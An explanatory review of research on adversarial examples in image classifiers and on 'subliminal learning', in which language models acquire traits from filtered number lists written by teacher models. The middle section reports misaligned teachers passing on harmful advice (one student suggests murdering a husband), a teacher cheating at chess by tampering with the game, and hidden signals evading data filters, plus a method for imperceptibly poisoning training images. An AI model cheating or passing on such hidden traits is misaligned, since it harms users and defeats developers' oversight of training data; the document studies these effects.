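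They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, with no adversary. As a control, they repeated the procedure using the features of an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | No attack | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
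| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. The results were similar when the new network had a different architecture from the one that supplied the features, so the rebuilt images did not simply encode one network's weights. Ordinary training therefore does not produce a fragile network on every dataset.

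Networks trained on the rebuilt images have only limited robustness, however. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested them with a stronger set of attacks and concluded that robust features alone are not enough to make a model robust. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, used attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255. Under these attacks, an adversarially trained network still classified 61.6% of images correctly, compared with only 2.0% for a network trained on rebuilt images.

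Crawford and colleagues offer a different explanation from Li and colleagues. They repeated the rebuilding step using the network trained on the rebuilt images. The new pictures looked like the random photographs the process started from, as happens with an ordinary network, whereas pictures rebuilt using an adversarially trained network look like the class in their label. They infer that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features, even though the images should have contained only robust ones. If so, the dataset itself is under-specified, because the rebuilt images match the robust network's features but a new network can fit them with other features.

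### Photographs with the wrong labels

Another experiment removes the evidence that people would use. Ilyas and colleagues built the training set as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. For each photograph, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one in the list.
3. Change the photograph slightly, by a length of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
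4. Label the changed photograph with the target class.

Under the fixed rule, for instance, every bird image is labeled "cat". A person sees only mislabeled birds, because the change connecting them with real cats is too faint to notice. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on the changed images and tested them on normal photographs with the correct labels. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes such as dog, bird and crab.

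| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed towards a fixed wrong class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks also did well on a separately collected set of test photographs, reaching 55% accuracy for random targets and 44% for the fixed rule, so the result probably didn't come from a peculiarity of the original test set.

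The fixed rule gives lower accuracy but stronger evidence that networks learn the faint patterns. Visible features are nearly useless for predicting the training label when targets are random, but they predict it perfectly under the fixed rule. A network could therefore fit the whole training set by learning to label birds as "cat", and so on for the other classes, but it would then get almost every normal photograph wrong. To classify 43.7% of them correctly, the network must have learned the faint patterns even though the visible features were enough to fit the training set.

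Ilyas and colleagues checked this by scoring the same network against the shifted labels, so that calling a bird "cat" counted as correct. It scored 16.2%. The network therefore followed the hidden pattern much more often than the visible one, although its answer matched neither label on about 40% of the photographs. When they used an adversarially trained network to alter the images, the result reversed, with scores of 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. An adversarially trained network relies much less on non-robust features, so attacking it adds few of them to the images.

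Other researchers have repeated the experiment with lower but still clearly positive results. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, who used the images to study what non-robust features respond to, got 46.8% and 21.9%. The exact figure therefore depends on the details of training and attack.

Ilyas and colleagues also used relabelled images to test their idea that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks share non-robust features. They trained five architectures on images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. This correlation supports their idea but does not explain why networks share features. In Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets, a shared bias towards the simplest feature was enough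 to make attacks transfer.

### The dispute over bugs and features

Ilyas and colleagues claim in their paper's title that adversarial examples are features, not bugs. A bug here is a direction in which one trained network's output changes even though that direction has no predictive value for normal images. If all adversarial examples were bugs, better training might remove them without giving up any useful evidence. The online journal *Distill* published critical comments on the paper, and the group answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

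Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, points out that the small changes might carry visible features in weakened form. For example, if a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and the labels are random, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the labels, but an adversary that shifts it by 0.1 towards each assigned label creates a correlation of 0.1. A model could learn this weak cue and apply it to normal photographs. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target images using only ten features whose robustness follows from a formula, and it classified 23.5% of the normal test images correctly.

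Goh compares the linear classifier's 23.5% accuracy with a total accuracy of 88%, but the 88% appears to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The classifier used CIFAR-10, where the total is 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger share of the result than Goh's comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since more complex features might leak too.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed rule partly because of this problem. If every cat is labeled "dog", the cat-or-dog feature has a correlation of −1 with the label, and a shift of 0.1 only raises it to −0.9, so the feature is still associated with the wrong label. Goh's own test supports this. The linear classifier trained on the fixed-rule images scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Leakage weakens the random-target result but does not explain the fixed-rule one.

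Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the changed images pass on what the first network had learned, through a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues largely accept this description. New networks with other architectures also learn from the images, so the images cannot be passing on particular weights. If they pass on features instead, those features must still predict the labels of normal photographs, or the new network would do poorly when tested on them.

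*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents adversarial examples that do behave like bugs. The method changes an image so that a target network gives a chosen wrong answer while ten other networks, trained for the same task from different random starts, still give the right one. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these images and with ordinary adversarial examples, allowing larger changes to the images than Ilyas and colleagues had allowed.

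| Adversarial examples | Fool a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on them, true labels | Accuracy after training on them, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Made to fool only one network | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both methods fooled the target network more than 99% of the time. But a network trained on examples from the second learned almost nothing useful about normal photographs and relied on the visible features, as a person would. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to rule out bugs. They say the result strengthens the evidence that transfer is linked to useful features, since the examples that did not fool other networks were also useless for training a new one.

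Nakkiran also objects to the formal definition. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the data, so every dataset contains non-robust features by this definition. Goh gives an example in which mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition allows such mixtures, but point out that they cannot explain the fixed-rule experiment. An attack on a mixture would flip only the useless part. The useful part would still indicate the original class, so a network trained on the result would fail on normal photographs. The experiment can therefore still be evidence for hidden features, even though the definition is too broad to describe them well.

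Nakkiran worked out a practical consequence of the relabelled images by renaming the classes. Someone who imperceptibly changes every training image, without changing the correct labels, can make the trained network call cats "bird" and dogs "deer". Using the original CIFAR-10 result, Nakkiran calculates that the network would give the shifted answer 43.7% of the time.

### Are the hidden features useful for anything else?

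A pattern might help a classifier predict labels but be useless for anything else. Li and colleagues tested this with methods that learn from images without labels. One method learns to match two altered versions of the same photograph, another fills in missing patches, and a third removes added noise. They used each method to train a network on images rebuilt from an ordinary classifier, then attached a linear classifier to measure how much the network had learned about the classes. They divided the linear classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with normal photographs.

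On CIFAR-10, the lowest of these ratios was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, the ratios were 0.134 and 0.672. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of training rather than real features.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Images rebuilt from an ordinary classifier still look mostly like the random photographs they started from. A method trained without labels is likely to learn the prominent visible content, which in these images is unrelated to the class, rather than the faint pattern that matches the class. Li and colleagues also did not use the relabelled images. Their result is good evidence that what a network learns depends on its training task, but a feature that does not help a network fill in missing patches can still predict labels well.

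Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, asked whether the hidden features are as foreign to people as they look. Such a feature might respond to a quirk of the dataset unrelated to the animal, or to a small part of something people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on relabelled images and tested them on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should be useful. A network that had learned only quirks of the dataset would do no better than chance on this test.

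With the fixed rule, the networks scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and between 21.8% and 24.4% on nine animal classes from ImageNet, where chance is about 11%. These scores are modest, but the fixed rule should push them below chance if the hidden and visible features have nothing in common. At least some non-robust features are therefore fragments of patterns that people use. People may not recognise a fragment in an adversarial change because the rest of the pattern is missing.

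The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, considers the possibility that some features used by image classifiers are beyond human perception. Science might then progress by using properties that nobody can see or understand. Buckner warns that a property's success in prediction does not show that it is real. A lens flare in a photograph helps to predict where the sun is, but it comes from the camera rather than from an object in the scene. Some hidden features could similarly come from how neural networks process images, and Buckner argues that scientists need a theory of these artefacts before they can rely on the features.

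### Separating the two kinds of adversarial example

If both bugs and features exist, it matters how common each is. Crawford and colleagues developed a measure of this by training four more copies of the attacked network with different random seeds. They average the copies' outputs for the original image and for the adversarial one, then calculate

distance between the two averages ÷ typical distance between normal images of the two classes

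A value near 1 means that the attack changes the other copies' responses about as much as replacing a picture of a bird with a picture of a cat would. A value near 0 means that their responses hardly change, so the attack exploited a bug in one network.

The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a value below 0.1. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

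| Largest change to any colour value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs account for most successful attacks when the attacker can change the image very little, but almost none when the limit is 8/255, a common setting in this research. Attacks that rely on bugs also usually fail if the image is then altered slightly. Crawford and colleagues made a set of adversarial examples designed to fool only one network and applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to them. The network returned to the correct answer in 86% of cases, whereas ordinary adversarial examples still fooled it 95% of the time after the same changes.

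Sharpness-aware minimisation removed many of the bugs, but it left the features as fragile as before. An attacker needed to change colour values by about 0.013 on average to alter the features in both the ordinary network and the sharpness-aware one. Adversarial training raised this to 0.051. A network can thus lose some of its adversarial weakness while still using the same hidden features.

The measure treats anything the copies share as a feature of the data, but copies with the same architecture could share a weakness because of their inductive bias. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

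### More features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks represent hidden features in such a fragile way because they have too little room to keep features separate. A layer with 20 neurons outputs 20 numbers, which define a point in a 20-dimensional space. Many researchers think that networks represent each feature as a direction in such a space. At most 20 directions can be at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than 20 features in this layer has to let some directions overlap, which is called superposition.

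When features overlap, activating one also activates its neighbours a little. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs if only a few features are present at a time, because the network can learn to ignore weak signals. But an attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose a target feature has an overlap of 0.2 with each of 100 others. Raising each of them by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 to the target, as much as if it were fully present, without changing the target directly. Many tiny changes add up, as with the 3,072 colour values, and the attacker can repeat this at every layer.

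Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then try to reconstruct them. When fewer features were present at a time, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training reduced this packing, which is known as superposition. But vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict.

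The evidence from full-sized networks is indirect, because nobody can yet count their features or adjust superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. These descriptions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, as expected if those versions had less superposition. A strong attack also increased the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, though a weaker one-step attack hardly changed it. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. Their experiments support the weaker claim, but they changed superposition and observed the effect only in the small networks.

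Superposition and non-robust features can both be part of the explanation. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial changes contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with the target, which would explain why a new network can learn from relabelled images. According to Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to pack and superposition decreases.

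Elimadi used the same kind of small network but decided in advance which features would be robust, multiplying the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinarily trained networks dropped none at two of these levels.

The match is striking, but it results partly from the experiment's design. The small networks reconstruct their inputs and have no labels to predict, so a "non-robust" feature here is a weak one. The attacker's budget was roughly 1, a tenth of the average length of an input. That is at least five times the largest value a weak feature can take, so an attack could easily erase or imitate a weak feature, while a strong one would survive. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training drops more features than ordinary training. The experiment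 shows that the proposed mechanism can work, and Elimadi names a test on real networks as the next step.

### Does the objective favour hidden features?

The example with 3,072 values and a shape is a structural conflict, but it is less clear whether CIFAR-10 is one too. The relabelled images show that hidden features are enough to classify many photographs, but not that they add anything to the visible ones. The adversarially trained network's lower accuracy, 90.8% against 95.3%, is consistent with a conflict but does not prove one.

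Ilyas and colleagues also describe a case in which accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Each input has two coordinates, and a classifier that uses only the first is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Many other classifiers are also perfectly accurate, so held-out accuracy cannot distinguish between them. Yet training with any standard loss leads to a classifier that uses the second coordinate and is easy to attack. This is probably because standard losses fall as the classifier becomes more confident in correct answers. Using a second predictive feature can increase that confidence and lower the loss, even when the classifier already makes no mistakes.

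Nakkiran's "adversarial squares" show another reason training can miss a robust solution. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% of them have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it was 99.9% accurate on them, after which a change of 0.01 reversed almost all its answers. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but it became fragile as it overfitted by memorising the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues note that the weakness does not appear without label noise or overfitting.

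Real networks seem to combine these cases. The bugs that Crawford and colleagues measured differ between copies of the same network, as under-specification predicts, and sharpness-aware minimisation removes many of them. The copies share the non-robust features, so either the objective favours those features or the copies have a common inductive bias. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks with the same architecture trained on different tasks. If the architecture alone produced the shared features, the opposite should have happened. The training task evidently has a large influence, though these experiments do not separate what the task rewards from what gradient descent happens to learn first.

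## Language models trained on signals people cannot read

Networks trained on the relabelled photographs learned something true about animals from changes too faint to see. Language models can also learn from patterns people cannot read, but what they learn may be unrelated to the data's apparent subject. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on lists of numbers written by other models, and this changed which animal the fine-tuned models named as their favourite. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

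### From a list of numbers to a favourite animal

Developers often use distillation to train one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The main experiment has five steps:

1. Give a language model a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, that tells it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of three-digit numbers.
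3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction. This copy is the student.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student. The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Both students trained on numbers, so number training alone does not explain the difference.

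Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still became more likely to give harmful answers. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one student gave the advice that Live Science used as the title of its article: *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

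The effect also appeared when the teachers wrote code or step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, Cloud and colleagues kept only solutions that reached the right answer and contained no sign of misalignment. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's solutions still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

The *Nature* paper lists as a limitation that a favourite animal is a simple trait. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits. They trained a teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when they changed which layers they trained. A control student, trained on answers from a model that had not been taught to count, scored 26.6%. In another experiment, they modified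 a teacher so that it cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on this teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. In the chess experiment, students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number, which gave them more information than the lists alone.

In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected that the filters may have missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers could not identify which trait they came from better than chance. Cloud and colleagues also read many examples and found no sign of the traits.

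Changing the student gives better evidence that leftover references to owls in the lists do not explain the effect, since any capable model should pick those up. Lists written by GPT-4.1 nano changed students built on GPT-4.1 nano but had no reliable effect on students built on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

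### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues prove that if a student model starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small training step towards the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. This holds for any input, including random numbers.

The reason is easiest to see in a simplified case, similar to the one that Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The teacher starts from the shared weights and takes one small training step Δ, which lowers its own loss. The student then takes one small step to bring its output on some input x closer to the teacher's. For small steps, outputs change almost in proportion to the weights, so the gap between the two outputs is about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each weight affects each output on x. With a squared-error loss and a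 learning rate η, the student's step is

s = η Jᵀ J Δ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's is

Δ · s = η ‖JΔ‖²

This is a square times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. The teacher's step was in the direction that lowers the teacher's loss fastest, so any small step that overlaps with it also lowers that loss. If the teacher was learning to recognise digits, the student gets slightly better at it too, whatever x was.

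In an example network with two weights, the teacher's step is (0.1, 0.2), and the output on x rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. The gap between the teacher's and student's outputs is then 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With η = 0.1, the student's step is 0.1 × 0.1 × (3, −1) = (0.03, −0.01). The student's second weight moves the opposite way from the teacher's, but the overlap between the two steps is still positive, at 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001. If the student had started from different weights than the teacher, part of the gap would come from that difference. A gap of −0.5, for example, would reverse the direction of the student's step and make the overlap −0.005.

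The theorem covers only one training step, while real training takes thousands. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. The owl teacher gets its preference from a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged, so the theorem does not directly explain the best-known result.

It applies more closely to a demonstration with handwritten digits by Cloud and colleagues. Their network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs that stand for nothing. They trained a teacher on digits using only the ten digit outputs, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to classify digits even though its training included no digit images or labels.

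In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this 100 times. The students' accuracy averaged 55% and ranged from 26% to 76%, where chance is 10%. At each step, they compared the direction that would best match the extra outputs with the direction that would best improve digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of the steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle).

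They then trained students with that small shared component removed from every step. These students matched the extra outputs just as well, but their accuracy on digits was 10%. So two students can do equally well on everything the training measures even though only one has learned to read digits.

### How numbers could carry a preference

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or short strings of digits. Zur, Loftus and colleagues propose in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) that some pairs of tokens are entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. A model has tens of thousands of tokens but only thousands of dimensions in which to represent them, so their representations must overlap. Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to the same kind of overlap.

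On this account, instructing the teacher to love owls makes it more likely to write both "owl" and an entangled number such as 087. The number then appears more often in the teacher's lists, and the student learns from them to write 087 more often, which also makes the student more likely to write "owl".

Zur and colleagues tested the link without any fine-tuning. When they told Qwen2.5 that it loved the number 23, the probability that it named cats as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also unusually common in that animal's dataset. But when they stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from sampling tokens with a probability below 5%, which should remove most entangled numbers, the success rate for owls fell only from 60% to about 28%.

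Schrodi and colleagues have stronger evidence that entanglement is not the whole explanation. When they removed the entangled tokens from the training data, the preference still passed to the student, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Schrodi and colleagues point instead to divergent tokens. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would continue most lists the same way, but at a few positions one would write a 4 where the other would write a 7. In the masking test, the student still trains on the lists, but the loss excludes its predictions at those positions. This removes most of the effect, according to Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*.

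Masking locates the signal, but it does not explain why learning to write a 4 should make a model favour owls. Part of the answer is that many weak signals add up. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, measure how much an instruction s favours a reply r to a prompt p by

log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p)

The teacher wrote its lists under the owl instruction, so this difference is positive on average, though tiny for any one list. If it averages 0.01, the total over 10,000 lists is 100, and the whole dataset is e¹⁰⁰ times as probable with the instruction as without it. The 3,072 faint colour values added up to useful evidence in the same way. Fine-tuning trains the student to make the lists more probable, and the student can do this by behaving as if it had been given the instruction.

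Blank and colleagues found that a simple change inside the network could produce this effect. The change is a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The owl instruction acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and fine-tuning on the lists gives the student a similar vector. When the researchers cancelled the vector in a teacher with a preference for cats while it wrote its lists, the student acquired almost none of that preference. Cancelling the student's vector after training removed more than half of the effect but not all of it, so the vector is only part of the explanation.

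A vector of this kind changes how a model talks about animals and also shifts which numbers it chooses, in ways specific to that model. The filters remove everything about animals but leave the shifts in the numbers. A student with the same weights can reproduce those shifts by learning the vector, which also gives it the effect on animals. In another model, the vector for owls would shift the numbers differently, which would explain why the effect rarely crosses between models. The account also predicts that a preference will not pass to a student if the vector cannot produce it in the original model. For four of the 16 animals that Blank and colleagues tested, the vector could not change the original model's preference, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

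The student may learn something weaker than a preference. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on lists from a teacher told to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). They seem to have learned the topic of cats but not the teacher's attitude towards them. However, students of teachers told to hate owls or the colour crimson rarely named either as a favourite.

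### Low-rank adapters and the dispute over them

Most researchers who study the effect in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do not retrain the whole network. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter adjusts 64,000. A rank-1 adapter can only add more or less of one fixed vector to a layer's output, depending on how strongly the input matches one pattern.

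Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) found that the effect rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank. The table gives the share of answers containing "wolf" from Qwen2.5 students of a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The share was 8.9% before training. The columns differ only in whether the system prompt used in training and testing identified the student as Qwen or Claude.

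| Rank | "You are Qwen" | "You are Claude" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 38.9% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 65.6% |
| 16 | 22.0% | 75.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 74.4% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 67.2% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 56.5% |
| 512 | 10.3% | 14.4% |

With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three open-weight models.

The effect usually appeared only when the system prompt in testing matched the one in training. A rank-32 student trained with a prompt that called it Qwen named wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt and in 12.9% when the prompt was empty. For one student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, the rate fell from 97.9% under that prompt to 0.9% under the Qwen prompt. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by switching the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen". They conclude that subliminal learning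 is a fragile product of particular LoRA settings and prompts.

This conclusion leaves the original GPT results unexplained. Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent effects in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface, and much less consistent ones in open-weight models. OpenAI does not disclose how the interface fine-tunes a model. The results may fit Nief's account if it uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), but if it adjusts all the weights, the effect cannot be only an artefact of LoRA.

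In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues replied that the rise and fall came from using one learning rate for every rank, when low-rank adapters need a higher one. They reproduced the curve for cats at the shared rate. When they instead chose the best rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

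Full fine-tuning also produced the effect when there was more training data. With 500,000 different lists, students at every rank tested and the fully fine-tuned student acquired the preference for cats. For dogs, full fine-tuning needed a million lists. Training longer on the same lists did not make up for having fewer of them. High-rank students showed less of the effect after 40 passes through 10,000 lists than after two passes through 25,800.

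Penalising large changes to the weights had a similar result. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists never named cats, but one trained with the penalty named them 78% of the time. Low rank, penalties and more data all make it harder for a student to memorise individual lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that this pushes the student towards a simpler solution, a single change that accounts for all the lists, and that this change carries the preference. Marty and colleagues' compression theory predicts the same shift, since each new list increases the information needed to memorise the lists but not the information needed for a general rule. However, Feng and colleagues have no independent measure of how simple a preference is.

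Subliminal learning therefore does not require LoRA, although LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce. The reply is weaker evidence of how often the effect would arise by accident, because Feng and colleagues picked the learning rates that gave the most transfer. When they instead picked the rates that gave the best predictions on held-out lists, as a developer might, cats and dolphins still showed the effect at low ranks, but owls and dogs showed little at any rank. They also tested their students under the same default system prompt as in training, so Nief's finding about matching prompts stands. LoRA is no longer needed to explain the OpenAI results, but nobody outside the company can check which explanation is right.

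### Evidence about the teacher

The hidden patterns in relabelled photographs contain evidence about the world, which networks with other architectures can also use. The patterns in the number lists are evidence only about the model that wrote them, since no fact about the world makes "owl" the right answer to a question about a favourite animal. For the most part, only a closely related model can use these patterns.

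Some transfer also occurs between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists, written by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

Traits pass between model families more easily when the teacher writes ordinary text, but people may then be able to read part of the signal. Feng and colleagues examined one such dataset, from a teacher told to favour Catholicism, and found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200, although the dataset's makers had filtered out anything that seemed to hint at the preference. With new data and a different model as the filter, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often. Hickok's suspicion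 about filtering is therefore more plausible for text than for numbers.

Subliminal learning is an extreme case of under-specification, because the training data contain nothing about the questions used to detect it. A student model could learn to write numbers as its teacher does without changing its favourite animal. When Blank and colleagues trained students with a simpler optimisation algorithm, the students reached a similarly low training loss but did not acquire the teacher's preference.

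The objective rewards part of the hidden signal. Blank and colleagues found that adding a teacher's steering vector to the original model made it better at predicting that teacher's lists. A student therefore predicts the lists better if it learns the vector's effect on numbers, but not if it learns the effect on answers about owls. The student's answers about owls change because its inherited weights link the two effects. The rank, the penalty and the amount of data influence whether training finds that solution or another.

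Retraining the student with new random seeds would reveal little of this freedom. Nief and colleagues found that the training seed mattered much less than the seed used to generate the teacher's lists. Testing the student on held-out lists would not reveal it either, because the lists contain no questions about animals. Even a developer who asked about animals could miss the change if they used a different system prompt.

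## Testing people and models on the same images and sounds

The relabelled photographs and number lists show what models can learn from patterns that people seem to miss. To find out what people actually miss, researchers give people and networks the same images or sounds to identify. Networks often use different evidence from people, but the size of the difference depends on the test, and people sometimes respond to the same faint patterns as networks.

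### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise that limits further processing in the brain. They then clicked one of 16 icons, such as a cat, a clock or a truck. Four convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

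The usual measure of shape bias is

shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. The measure counts only answers that match the shape or the texture, so a network that names the shape 11 times in 100, the texture 39 times and something else 50 times would also score 22%. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

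They then gave every ImageNet training photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can use shape, but ordinary ImageNet training doesn't require much use of it. A network that could see only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small for the outline of an object, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs. When it was trained and tested on repainted photographs, that figure was 10%.

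It is less clear whether the objective favours texture. Training on repainted images alone lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. This may be because texture carries information that shape lacks, or because the network had not been trained on ordinary photographs. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7%, but the network could have learned to use texture again during fine-tuning.

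### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the tests using images with conflicting cues skewed the results for both networks and people. The "texture" often contained pieces of shape. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives further examples of textures that contained outlines. The texture also covered the background, and networks tend to rely too much on whatever fills more of the picture. People answered by clicking on icons that show outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

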